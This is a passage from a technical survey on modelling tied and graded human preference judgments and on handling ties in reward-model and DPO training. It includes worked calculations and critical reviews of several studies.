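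Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found the same weakness using 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 3,455 pairs of chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes, and the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, with a single tie parameter, made errors of more than 10% on them. The researchers then gave each pair its own threshold, calculated by adding contributions from the two chatbots, and report that errors in fitting the ties fell by two orders of magnitude. One would expect a close fit, because the version they feature uses 20 tie parameters for each of 129 chatbots, or 2,580 parameters for 3,455 pairs. But they also report better predictions, and the need for more than one tie parameter seems well established. The choice of tie model affected the ranking of chatbots less than whether the researchers allowed for correlations in the chatbots'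 performance.

The tie parameter must also vary with the question. In Rao and Kupper's model, ties are most likely at d = 0, where their probability is 50% if ν = 3. When *PRIMEAPE* asked annotators which response was safer, at least 85.5% of judgments in every language were ties. Even if every pair were equal in safety, ν would have to be at least 12.8 to produce that rate.

Both models also predict that ties become less common as d moves away from zero, but the decline is gentle. Suppose equal models tie 35% of the time. When the stronger model wins 76% of the decisive votes, Davidson's model still predicts 31.5% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 29.8%, which are 0.90 and 0.85 times the rate for equal models. Tang and colleagues found that draws on Chatbot Arena were nearly as common between badly matched models as between well matched ones, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96 for the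 widest tenth of rating gaps. This result is compatible with Davidson's model if the stronger models in that tenth won about 76% of the decisive votes, but not if they won 90%, because the predicted tie rate would then fall to 24%.

### Choosing among three or more responses

Developers sometimes show annotators several responses to one prompt. Firth and colleagues extended Davidson's formula to this case and called the result the Davidson–Luce model. Each response's strength is e raised to the power of its reward. The probability that a response wins alone is proportional to its strength. The probability of a two-way or three-way tie for best is proportional to the geometric mean of the tied responses' strengths, multiplied by a tie parameter. Two-way and three-way ties have separate tie parameters.

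With three responses there are seven possible outcomes: three sole winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Suppose the responses are equally good, the two-way parameter is 2 and the three-way parameter is 3. The seven outcomes then have weights of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 12. Each response wins alone 8.3% of the time, each pair ties 16.7% of the time, and all three tie 25% of the time. (Firth and colleagues omit the factor of 2, so a two-way parameter of 2 corresponds to ν = 1 in the Davidson rows above.)

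The extension keeps a convenient property of Davidson's model, that a response with twice the strength of another is twice as likely to be the sole winner, however common ties are. In a balanced tournament of three-way contests, the model ranks competitors in the same order as a table with six points for winning alone, three for a two-way tie and two for a three-way tie. Like Davidson's model, it assumes that ties are most common among equally strong responses, and it needs an extra tie parameter for each size of tie.

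### Ties between strong competitors

Two chess masters of equal strength draw more often than two equally matched beginners, but all of these models predict the same draw rate for both pairs because their predictions depend only on relative strength. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) examined 19,453 international tournament games between players whose ratings differed by at most 200 points. The odds of a draw rose with the players' average rating, especially among the highest rated. Glickman suggests that this is because strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at countering each other's plans.

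His model replaces Davidson's fixed tie parameter with ν · e^(βm), where m is the average strength of the two players. Stronger pairs draw more often if β is positive, and average strength has no effect on draws if β is zero. The odds of a win against a loss do not depend on β, so the model still satisfies the choice axiom after adjusting for the advantage of playing white.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019. These tournaments are suitable because they match players of very different strengths in early rounds and similar strengths in later ones. He estimated β at 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.138. The full model scored 43,821 on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity, compared with 44,553 when β was fixed at zero. Lower scores are better, and a difference of two or three counts as support for the lower-scoring model.

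The draw rate rises less with player strength than Glickman suggests. For two players of strength 0, which corresponds to a rating of 1500, the estimates imply a draw rate of 24% if neither has the advantage of playing white. Glickman gives 49% for two players of strength 2, rated about 1850, but that calculation leaves the players' win terms at their values for strength 0. His formula gives 28% for these players and 34% for two players rated about 2200.

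### Two good responses and two bad ones

If responses behaved like chess players, two excellent ones would tie more often than two poor ones separated by the same reward difference. With Glickman's estimates, used here only as an illustration, two responses of strength 2 would tie 28% of the time, compared with 20% for two of strength −2. If both kinds of pair were equally common, a tie would therefore raise the probability that the responses were good from 50% to 59%.

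Such a model would also be harder to use in direct preference optimization, because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels in d but would remain in m.

Some comparisons may follow the chess pattern, because correct answers to a factual question resemble each other, while wrong answers can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees. But an annotator who finds both responses useless may declare a tie because they see no point in choosing. The Vienna data fit this second pattern slightly better. London was the most popular university, and its ratios of ties to the geometric mean of wins and losses were between 0.16 and 0.23. Stockholm was the least popular, and its ratios against the four universities other than London were between 0.25 and 0.41. With only six universities, this difference could easily reflect something other than popularity.

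Modelling votes of "both are bad" may require a threshold on the quality of each response. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a voter who rejects both responses if neither reaches an acceptable level of quality. If that level is 2, responses of quality 3 and 2 produce a winner, while responses of quality 1 and 0 produce a vote of "both are bad", although d = 1 for both pairs. Rao and Kupper's threshold applies to the difference between the responses, so it cannot reproduce this pattern for any value of ν.

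Researchers studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair, while the share of ties did not change. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters seem to have become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

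Researchers who merged the two buttons into one tie category would see the tie parameter rise month after month, even though the models had stayed the same. Merging them could also make β negative, because bad pairs would gain extra "ties" that good pairs would not. Researchers therefore need to know which buttons annotators had before applying the chess result to them. With a separate button for bad pairs, they could estimate β from the remaining ties and model the rejections with a quality threshold.

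## Dropping, splitting or modelling ties in training

Developers who train models on preference data can handle ties in four ways. They can drop the tied pairs, keep them with a soft label of 0.5, or use forced choice, which doesn't let annotators declare a tie. They can also replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability, such as Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's.

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1. For a pair labeled 0.5, the training loss is the average of the losses for "first is better" and "second is better". A Bradley–Terry model can therefore train on tied pairs even though it has no third outcome for ties.

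### What developers have done with ties

The 0.5 label dates from early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers labeled a pair 0.5 if the person called the clips equally good, and left it out if the person could not compare them. OpenAI also used 0.5 labels for ties to train the reward model for WebGPT (2021), which answered questions by searching the web. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) still lists 0, 1 and 0.5 as the usual labels.

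Developers who use DPO have tended to drop ties. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 on pairs with a "better" or "significantly better" response and discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which keeps most close pairs out of the dataset. Both accounts date from 2024, and newer models may be trained differently. But in 2025, Wang and colleagues also excluded pairs whose ratings averaged zero when they trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference.

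Chen and colleagues consider dropping ties wasteful, because developers throw away judgments that annotators have already spent time making. Dropping ties can also change the estimate of d.

### How each treatment changes the estimate

Suppose the true reward difference d is 1 and many annotators judge the pair. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their votes estimates d as the logarithm of the odds, which are the first response's share of the votes divided by the second's. The table gives the expected votes per 100 annotators and the resulting estimates, first with the tie parameters from the earlier comparison of the two models, then with smaller ones that make evenly matched responses tie 20% of the time.

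| True model | First | Tie | Second | Estimate, ties dropped | Estimate, ties coded 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 14.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 10.9 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.25 | 59.8 | 18.1 | 22.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 1.5 | 64.4 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 1.19 | 0.96 |

In the top row, dropping ties leaves odds of 38.7 to 14.3, or 2.72, and the estimate is the logarithm of the odds, which is 1. Coding ties as 0.5 adds 23.5 votes to each side, which lowers the odds to 62.2 to 37.8, or 1.65, and the estimate to 0.5. When ν = 1, this estimate is exactly half the true value for any d, because Davidson's model then gives the same probabilities as two independent judgments, each based on half of d, with a tie when they disagree. Splitting the ties recovers the average of those two judgments.

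If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping ties overstates the difference and splitting them understates it. Stricter filtering makes the overstatement worse. If developers kept only pairs for which the annotator perceived a difference of at least 2, the estimate would be 1.74, and it would approach 2 as they raised that minimum further. The same could happen in datasets that exclude "slightly better" judgments as well as ties.

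Giving ties their own likelihood recovers d = 1 if the developer chooses the right model. If annotators follow Davidson's model with ν = 1 and the developer fits Rao and Kupper's, estimating ν from the same votes, the estimate of d is 0.67. If annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 3 and the developer fits Davidson's, the estimate is 1.47. Every treatment of ties therefore depends on an assumption about why annotators call them.

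These errors matter because the size of d determines how far training moves the language model. With β = 0.1, a DPO model that fully fits a difference of 1 raises the odds of writing the preferred response rather than the rejected one by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. For a difference of 0.5 the factor is about 150, and for 1.47 it is over two million. Training moves the odds towards these values but normally stops well before reaching them.

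If every reward difference came out half as large, a developer could halve β and get the same language model, but tie rates vary. In *PRIMEAPE*, ties on overall quality were far more common in Urdu than in Hindi, so coding them as 0.5 would probably shrink the Urdu preferences much more, and no single β would correct both. The errors can also make the reward differences inconsistent with each other. If A is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than C, dropping ties under Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 3 gives a difference of 1.47 for each step but 2.80 for A against C, rather than 2.94, so no three rewards fit all the votes exactly.

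### Forced choices and coin flips

The effect of a forced choice on the estimate depends on how annotators handle the pairs they would have called tied. In Rao and Kupper's account, annotators still perceive a slight difference within these pairs. If they choose according to that difference, their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the estimate is 1. The estimate is also 1 under Davidson's model, because the choice axiom keeps the odds the same with or without a tie option.

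Annotators who see no difference may instead choose at random, which has the same expected effect as a 0.5 label. Suppose a model assigns d = 1 to a tied pair. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the first response and 1.31 if they pick the second. The average is 0.81, the same as the loss for a label of 0.5, and the average update to the model is also the same. A single random choice is noisier, however. It permanently labels one response as the winner, and a large network may memorize that label.

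Some annotators may always pick the response they see first. With Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 3, the estimate would then be 2.10 if the better response came first and −0.10 if it came second. Randomizing the order would return the average share of votes to what coin flips produce.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, build their argument on the coin flip. They assume that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model, which they call BTT, and choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these forced choices recovers the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie. Its estimate is therefore

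d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)·e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν·e^(−d)) ]

For d = 1 and ν = 3, the fraction is 9.68/12.21 and its logarithm is −0.23, which gives the 0.77 in the table. The shrinkage cannot exceed log((1 + ν²)/2ν), or 0.51 here, but it is proportionally larger for small differences. Differences near zero shrink by about 25%, and a difference of 3 shrinks by about 15%.

The proof is sound, but the assumption of random choice is doubtful. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators showed a consistent preference in nearly half of the equally rated pairs, so they were clearly not just choosing at random, although equal ratings are not the same as declared ties.

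Liu and colleagues tested their argument on annotators simulated to behave as the argument assumes. They trained one reward model on data with ties and another on data with each tie replaced by a coin flip. The model trained with ties came closer to the true reward differences, but only by 0.02 for ν = 2 and 0.04 for ν = 10. This benefit was small compared with the shrinkage of up to 1.62 that the formula allows at ν = 10, perhaps because the simulated rewards were close together.

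They also propose a correction for existing forced-choice data, which subtracts the estimated bias from the model's current d before computing the loss. As described, the correction seems to work in the wrong direction. The bias is negative when d is positive, so subtracting it makes the adjusted difference larger than d. Training stops when the adjusted difference matches the votes, so d itself settles at a lower value. With a true difference of 1 and ν = 3, d would settle at 0.58, further from 1 than the 0.77 it would reach without the correction.

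The correction nevertheless raised accuracy in one experiment. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of over 160,000 forced choices. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 53.3% with plain DPO and 60.4% with the correction at ν = 5. Accuracy depends only on whether d has the right sign, so the gain is not evidence that the model measured preference strength better. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, two language models used as judges chose the corrected version's responses in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

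### A separate loss for ties

Chen and colleagues built the two tie models into DPO. They compute d from the language model's probabilities as usual, and mark each pair as either a clear preference or a tie. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of that outcome. DPO-RK takes the probability from Rao and Kupper's model:

Clear preference: log(1 + ν·e^(−d))

Tie: log(1 + ν·e^(−d)) + log(1 + ν·e^d) − log(ν² − 1)

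DPO-D takes it from Davidson's:

Clear preference: log(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2))

Tie: log(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν·e^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log(2ν)

In both variants, the loss for a clear preference keeps falling as d grows, so training keeps increasing d. The loss for a tie is lowest at d = 0 and rises in both directions. The table compares this tie loss with the loss for a 0.5 label in plain DPO, again with ν = 3 for DPO-RK and ν = 1 for DPO-D.

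| d | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, tie | DPO, label of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

Suppose the model currently assigns d = 1 to a tied pair. Under DPO-RK, the first response has a 47.5% chance of winning and the second a 10.9% chance. The loss rises with d at a rate equal to the gap, 0.37, so training pushes d towards zero. Davidson's model pushes less strongly, at a rate of 0.12, which is half the gap between its two win probabilities. The 0.5 label also pushes d towards zero, at a rate of 0.23. If plain DPO is given a named winner for the tied pair, its loss keeps falling as d increases, so there is no value at which d would settle.

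Before DPO training begins, the language model is identical to its reference model, so d = 0 for every pair and the tie losses are at their minimum. Ties therefore have no effect until the clear preferences have moved the model, after which they pull d for the tied pairs back towards 0. They constrain only the difference between the two responses, so if both became ten times less probable, d and the tie loss would not change.

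In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553, at most about 2% of the dataset. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B with either plain DPO, which used the original forced choices, or a version of DPO with Rao and Kupper's tie loss. The tie version's advantage grew with the proportion of ties in the training data, and was clear when the data contained only ties. But training on ties alone with the tie loss should leave the model where it started, so this result suggests that plain DPO on those pairs is worse than no training, not that the model learned something useful from the ties.

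### Experiments with tied translations and summaries

Chen and colleagues built tied pairs from machine translations. They had a language model, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, write 32 translations of each sentence, then scored them with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as its nominal winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese–English and about 800 of each for French–English.

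The existing human comparisons of Reddit post summaries did not identify ties. The researchers first trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each post as tied. This made about 15% of the pairs ties.

Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with their nominal winners, reduced performance on all three tasks. It also kept the trained model closer to its reference model, as measured by KL divergence, which increases as the two models' outputs drift apart. This would be expected if the nominal winners were close to arbitrary, because when two responses are equally likely to be preferred, the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's relative probability for them. In the translation data, half of the pairs were ties and would have had this effect.

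Plain DPO did worse with ties than without them at nearly every level of drift from the reference model, so changing β, which sets the penalty for drifting, would not have removed the drop in performance.

DPO-RK and DPO-D showed no such loss when trained on the same clear and tied pairs. They performed about as well as plain DPO trained only on the clear pairs, and stayed closer to the reference model. Collecting these ties would therefore have been useful mainly to a developer who wanted to preserve the model's other behaviour as well as improve its translation score.

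The variants were better at recognizing ties. The researchers made a test set of Chinese–English translations with equal numbers of clear and tied pairs, and classified each pair by its more probable outcome. The results below use β = 0.1 and Rao and Kupper's probabilities.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
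| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Calling every pair clear would score 50% overall. DPO-D reached 73.8% with Davidson's probabilities, compared with 65.3% for DPO on clear pairs. Accuracy was lower at higher values of β. At β = 1, DPO on clear pairs scored 50.1% and DPO-RK 58.5%.

Some of the advantage comes from the scoring rule. With ν = 3, Rao and Kupper's model classifies a pair as tied if d is between −0.85 and 0.85. DPO-RK was trained with this boundary and plain DPO was not. But moving the boundary would not have helped DPO much. When DPO was trained on clear pairs only, its reward differences had a standard deviation of 12.0 on clear pairs and 13.2 on tied ones, so it often assigned a strong preference to two translations of nearly equal quality. For DPO-RK, the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3. This result is a problem for reading preference strength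 from a DPO model, since a large d may only mean that the training data contained no close pairs.

The test ties came from the same procedure as the training ties. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned what counts as a tie under BLEURT, which may differ from what people would call a tie.

### Tied solutions to mathematics problems

In slides for a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues extend the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model answers each problem eight times. If all eight answers are correct, two chosen at random form a tied pair. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solves 70.9% of the test problems. The researchers report that the tie variants outperform plain DPO and attribute this to better preservation of correct answers.

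That explanation is plausible. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, no pair contains a right and a wrong response, so a dataset of clear preferences leaves the problem out. Training on that dataset can then damage the model's performance on problems it can already solve. Including tied pairs puts those problems back, but this is an imperfect safeguard because the tie loss cannot stop two correct solutions from becoming less probable together.

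The revised version also uses a different kind of tie for translation, in which automatic metrics disagree about which of two translations is better. The slides report improvements on every metric. These ties are more like cases of conflicting reasons than cases of equal quality, but the loss still pulls d towards zero. The improvement suggests that this can be useful in training, even if zero misdescribes how the two translations compare.

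### TODO

TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization) has the same loss as DPO-RK, but Guo and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5 instead of 1.10. This makes ν about 1.65 and gives evenly matched responses a 24% chance of a tie. When ν is below 2, a tie is never the most probable of the three outcomes, so TODO at this setting can learn from ties but would never predict one. Guo and colleagues found that results changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8.

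They trained the language models Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0, 10, 20 or 30% were ties (pairs whose responses GPT-4 scored equally). The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before preference training, Mistral averaged 69.33 and Llama 71.06.

| Ties in training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
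|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, but ties do not explain much of its advantage. The largest gap, 4.78 points, came on data without ties. There, TODO differs from DPO only in requiring the preferred response to win by a margin, which makes each update larger while d is small. For Mistral, adding 10% ties improved DPO by more than four points, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found in translation. The swings between rows look more like training instability than an effect of ties. For Llama, every difference between the methods was below 0.7 points.

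Guo and colleagues' gradient analysis shows that, on tied pairs, TODO makes no update when the two rewards are equal, and otherwise makes one response more probable and the other less probable. This makes it hard to accept their argument that TODO learns more varied information because it can learn from both tied responses.

Another experiment is more informative because it used human votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on these votes with and without ties, then measured how often it correctly ranked pairs with a clear winner.

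| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.40% | 75.00% | 77.47% | 76.33% |
| TODO | 77.20% | 76.40% | 76.80% | 78.47% |

Training on ties reduced the accuracy of both methods on UltraFeedback. On the Arena human votes, it reduced DPO's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised TODO's by 1.7. The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the Arena test set was similar in size, a gain of 1.7 points from one training run could be due to chance.

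On MT Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored answers to open-ended questions, adding the Arena ties raised TODO's score from 5.52 to 5.83 and plain DPO's from 5.50 to 5.71. Ties from human votes may therefore help even when the training method doesn't model ties.

### Dropping ties or coding them as 0.5

In their studies, Chen, Guo, Liu and their colleagues compared tie losses with plain DPO, which needs a winner for every pair. Their results don't show whether simply labelling ties 0.5 would have worked as well. The table of losses suggests it might, because the 0.5 label's pull towards zero lies between those of the two tie models.

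Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared labelling ties 0.5 with dropping them, using world models rather than language models. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, and theirs were trained on three puzzle games. For each game position and move, the model proposed two results, and a program preferred the one closer to the true result, or called the pair a tie if both were equally far from it. The figures below are prediction errors after 10,000 labels, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. "Uniform" means the researchers sampled game positions evenly, and "targeted" means they favoured positions where the model was uncertain.

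| Game | Sampling | Ties dropped | Ties coded 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Uniform | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | Targeted | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Uniform | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | Targeted | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Uniform | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | Targeted | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Neither treatment was consistently better. The largest proportional difference was about 25%, for Sokoban with uniform sampling, and even there the 95% intervals overlapped. The researchers drop ties by default but conclude that their method is not sensitive to this choice.

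This result is weak evidence about human ties. The program never misjudged a close pair, so biases from imperfect perception could not arise. Some tied proposals may also have been identical, in which case the model would assign them d = 0 with or without a label.

### Ties from people and ties from scores

Most of these experiments did not use ties that people had declared.

| Study | Data | What counted as a tie |
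|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Translation | Closest BLEURT scores |
| Chen and colleagues | Summaries | Smallest reward difference in a DPO model |
| Chen and colleagues, revised version | Translation | Metrics that disagreed |
| Chen and colleagues, revised version | Mathematics | Two correct answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated rewards | Generated by Rao and Kupper's model |
| Liu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | A language model called the responses equally good |
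| Guo and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Equal GPT-4 scores |
| Guo and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Votes by visitors |
| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | Puzzle games | Equal distance from the correct result |

The distinction matters because most of the artificial ties are close by construction. When a researcher picks the two translations with the nearest scores, d is near zero on that measure, so a loss that pulls d towards zero is bound to fit them. Human ties are more varied. In Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 3, two responses with d = 1 tie almost as often as two equal ones. A person may also declare a tie because both responses are bad, or because some reasons favour one and some the other.

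A tie loss can handle ties at d = 1 because it balances each tie against the clear votes on similar pairs. But it treats every tie as evidence of closeness, so ties with other causes also pull d towards zero. Guo and colleagues' Arena experiment is the only one in the table that applies a tie loss to both kinds of tie, and it covers one language model and one tie rate.

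## What preference strength is and how it is measured

People use "preference strength" to mean at least four things. Researchers often use it for the size of the reward difference d. It can also mean the chance that an annotator who sees the same pair again will make the same choice, the share of annotators who pick the more popular response, or how much an annotator cares, as shown, for instance, by how long they would wait to get the better response.

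The Bradley–Terry model links the difference in score between two responses (d), the share of annotators who pick the better one, and how consistently one annotator chooses. It does not represent how much annotators care about the choice. If d = 1 for everyone, 73% of annotators pick the better response, and an annotator who answers twice independently picks the same response both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%.

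Two invented examples show that the share of annotators who choose a response doesn't reliably indicate how strongly each of them prefers it. In the first, two cover letters differ by a single misspelled word, which the instructions point out, and 99% of annotators pick the corrected letter. In the second, a user asks whether their city should ban cars from its centre, and one response argues for the ban while the other argues against it. Half the annotators strongly favour the ban and half strongly oppose it, and each would pick the response for their own side 99% of the time.

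| Quantity | Corrected letter | Car ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference fitted to all votes | 4.6 | 0 |
| Chance of repeating the choice | 98% | 98% |
| Share picking the more popular response | 99% | 50% |
| How much annotators care | Very little | A great deal |

A reward model fitted to these votes would assign a very strong preference to the spelling correction and none to the car ban. Fitting each camp separately would give reward differences of 4.6 and −4.6, which would still make the car ban look no more important than the spelling correction.

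How strongly people prefer one outcome to another matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the mediocre result is worth 0 and the catastrophe, which has a 5% probability, is worth −20. If the good result is worth 1, the risky action averages −0.05 and the safe one is better. If the good result is worth 3, the risky action averages 1.85 and is better. Both sets of values rank the three outcomes identically, so the ranking alone cannot show which action is better.

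### Consistent annotators and large differences

Estimating d from binary choices requires an assumption about how annotators make errors. In a more general version of the model, the probability of picking the first response is F(d/s), where F is a curve set by the shape of the error distribution and s is the typical size of an error. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve and fixes s at 1.

If s can vary, a consistent annotator with a small preference can look the same as an inconsistent annotator with a large one. An annotator with d = 0.5 and s = 0.2 picks the better response 92% of the time, and so does an annotator with d = 2.5 and s = 1. More votes from them on the same pair would not distinguish them.

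Estimates of preference strength also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses a normal distribution, while Bradley–Terry uses a logistic one. Cattelan fitted Thurstone's model to the Vienna students' choices of university and estimated a difference of 0.42 between London and Paris, which gives London a 66% chance of being chosen over Paris. Bradley–Terry needs a difference of 0.68 to give the same probability. This is partly because the models use different units, but rescaling can't make them agree at every probability. A response that wins 99% of votes has 4.2 times the lead of one that wins 75% under Bradley–Terry, but 3.4 times the lead under Thurstone's model.

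Most training datasets have only one label for each pair, which makes the problem worse. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a model fitted to such labels with no other constraint could increase its reward differences without limit, because a larger d always makes the recorded choice more probable. In practice, a neural network must give similar rewards to similar responses, so conflicting choices on similar pairs limit the differences. The resulting scale can still be strange. For example, Wang and colleagues report that their best Bradley–Terry reward model gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses.

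### Graded answers

Researchers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response instead of inferring it from their choices. A typical scale has five options for comparing one response with the other: much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse and much worse.

The cumulative model extends Rao and Kupper's threshold to these answers. The annotator perceives d plus a logistic error, and thresholds cut the range of perceived differences into intervals, one for each answer. With thresholds a and b on the positive side and −a and −b on the negative side, the probabilities are:

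P(first much better) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − d))

P(first slightly better) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d)) − 1 / (1 + e^(b − d))

P(about the same) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a − d)) − 1 / (1 + e^(a − d))

Replacing d with −d in the first two lines gives the probabilities for the second response. A tie is the middle answer, given when the perceived difference is between −a and a. If the scale has only three answers, b disappears and the formulas become Rao and Kupper's, with ν = e^a.

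The adjacent-categories model compares each answer with the next one up the scale. The odds between neighbouring answers are e^(d/2) multiplied by a constant that can differ from step to step. With three answers, this is Davidson's model. Cattelan considers the adjacent-categories model easier to interpret because each ratio compares two particular answers rather than groups of answers.

In the table, the cumulative model has a = 0.5 and b = 2, and the adjacent-categories model has constants that make the two models agree at d = 0.

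| d | Model | Second much better | Second slightly better | About the same | First slightly better | First much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 1 | Cumulative | 5% | 14% | 20% | 35% | 27% |
| 1 | Adjacent | 4% | 13% | 20% | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | Cumulative | 1% | 2% | 5% | 19% | 73% |
| 3 | Adjacent | 0% | 1% | 6% | 30% | 62% |

The models barely differ at d = 1, which may be why Agresti found that both fitted the typewriter ribbon data well.

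Grades can separate the consistent annotator from the inconsistent one only if both mean the same thing by "much better". Suppose both use it for perceived differences above 2. The consistent annotator (d = 0.5, s = 0.2) almost never says it, while the inconsistent one (d = 2.5, s = 1) says it 62% of the time. But if the consistent annotator uses "much better" for anything above 0.4, they also say it 62% of the time, and the grades no longer separate the two.

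People use scales differently. According to Cattelan, Ulf Böckenholt and William Dillon noticed in 1997 that some people use only part of a scale, and their model can give different groups of consumers different thresholds. Estimating each person's thresholds requires many answers from that person, and we still cannot tell from those answers whether someone who often says "much better" has stronger preferences or lower thresholds.

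Grades distinguish the cover letters from the car ban, since annotators would call the corrected letter slightly better, while those on each side of the car ban would call their preferred answer "much better". A cumulative model with a single d for each pair fits neither pattern well. With the thresholds in the table, no value of d makes "slightly better" more common than 36%, so the model cannot reproduce a pair for which all annotators choose that grade. For the car ban, the best fit is d = 0, where the model predicts that only 24% of answers will be "much better" for either side.

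### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers collected graded answers before they had an ordinal model for training on them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of adding grades to the Bradley–Terry loss. Meta's Llama 2 researchers subtracted a margin m from d, making the loss −log P(d − m). Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by a weight, and researchers at Apple used soft labels. The table shows typical values and the reward difference that minimizes the loss for each soft label.

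| Grade | Margin | Weight | Soft label | d for that soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | Not used | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Margins and weights both make training respond more to strong preferences. At a reward difference of d = 1, ordinary Bradley–Terry training pushes d upwards at a rate of 0.27. A margin of 3 raises the rate to 0.88, and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.81. At d = 5, the rate is still 0.12 with the margin but only 0.02 with the weight. Both methods keep pushing d upwards however large it gets. With a soft label, d settles at a finite value, so choosing 0.95 for "significantly better" amounts to declaring that such pairs have a reward difference of 2.94.

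Afsharrad and colleagues' objection that these methods correspond to no model of how people assign grades is too harsh for margins. The margin loss uses the probability that a perceived difference exceeds m, which is 1 / (1 + e^(m − d)). For the top grade, it is therefore the cumulative model's loss with a threshold fixed at m. For lower grades, it omits the upper threshold, so it treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". They also object that developers must choose the numbers by hand, which is true of all three methods.

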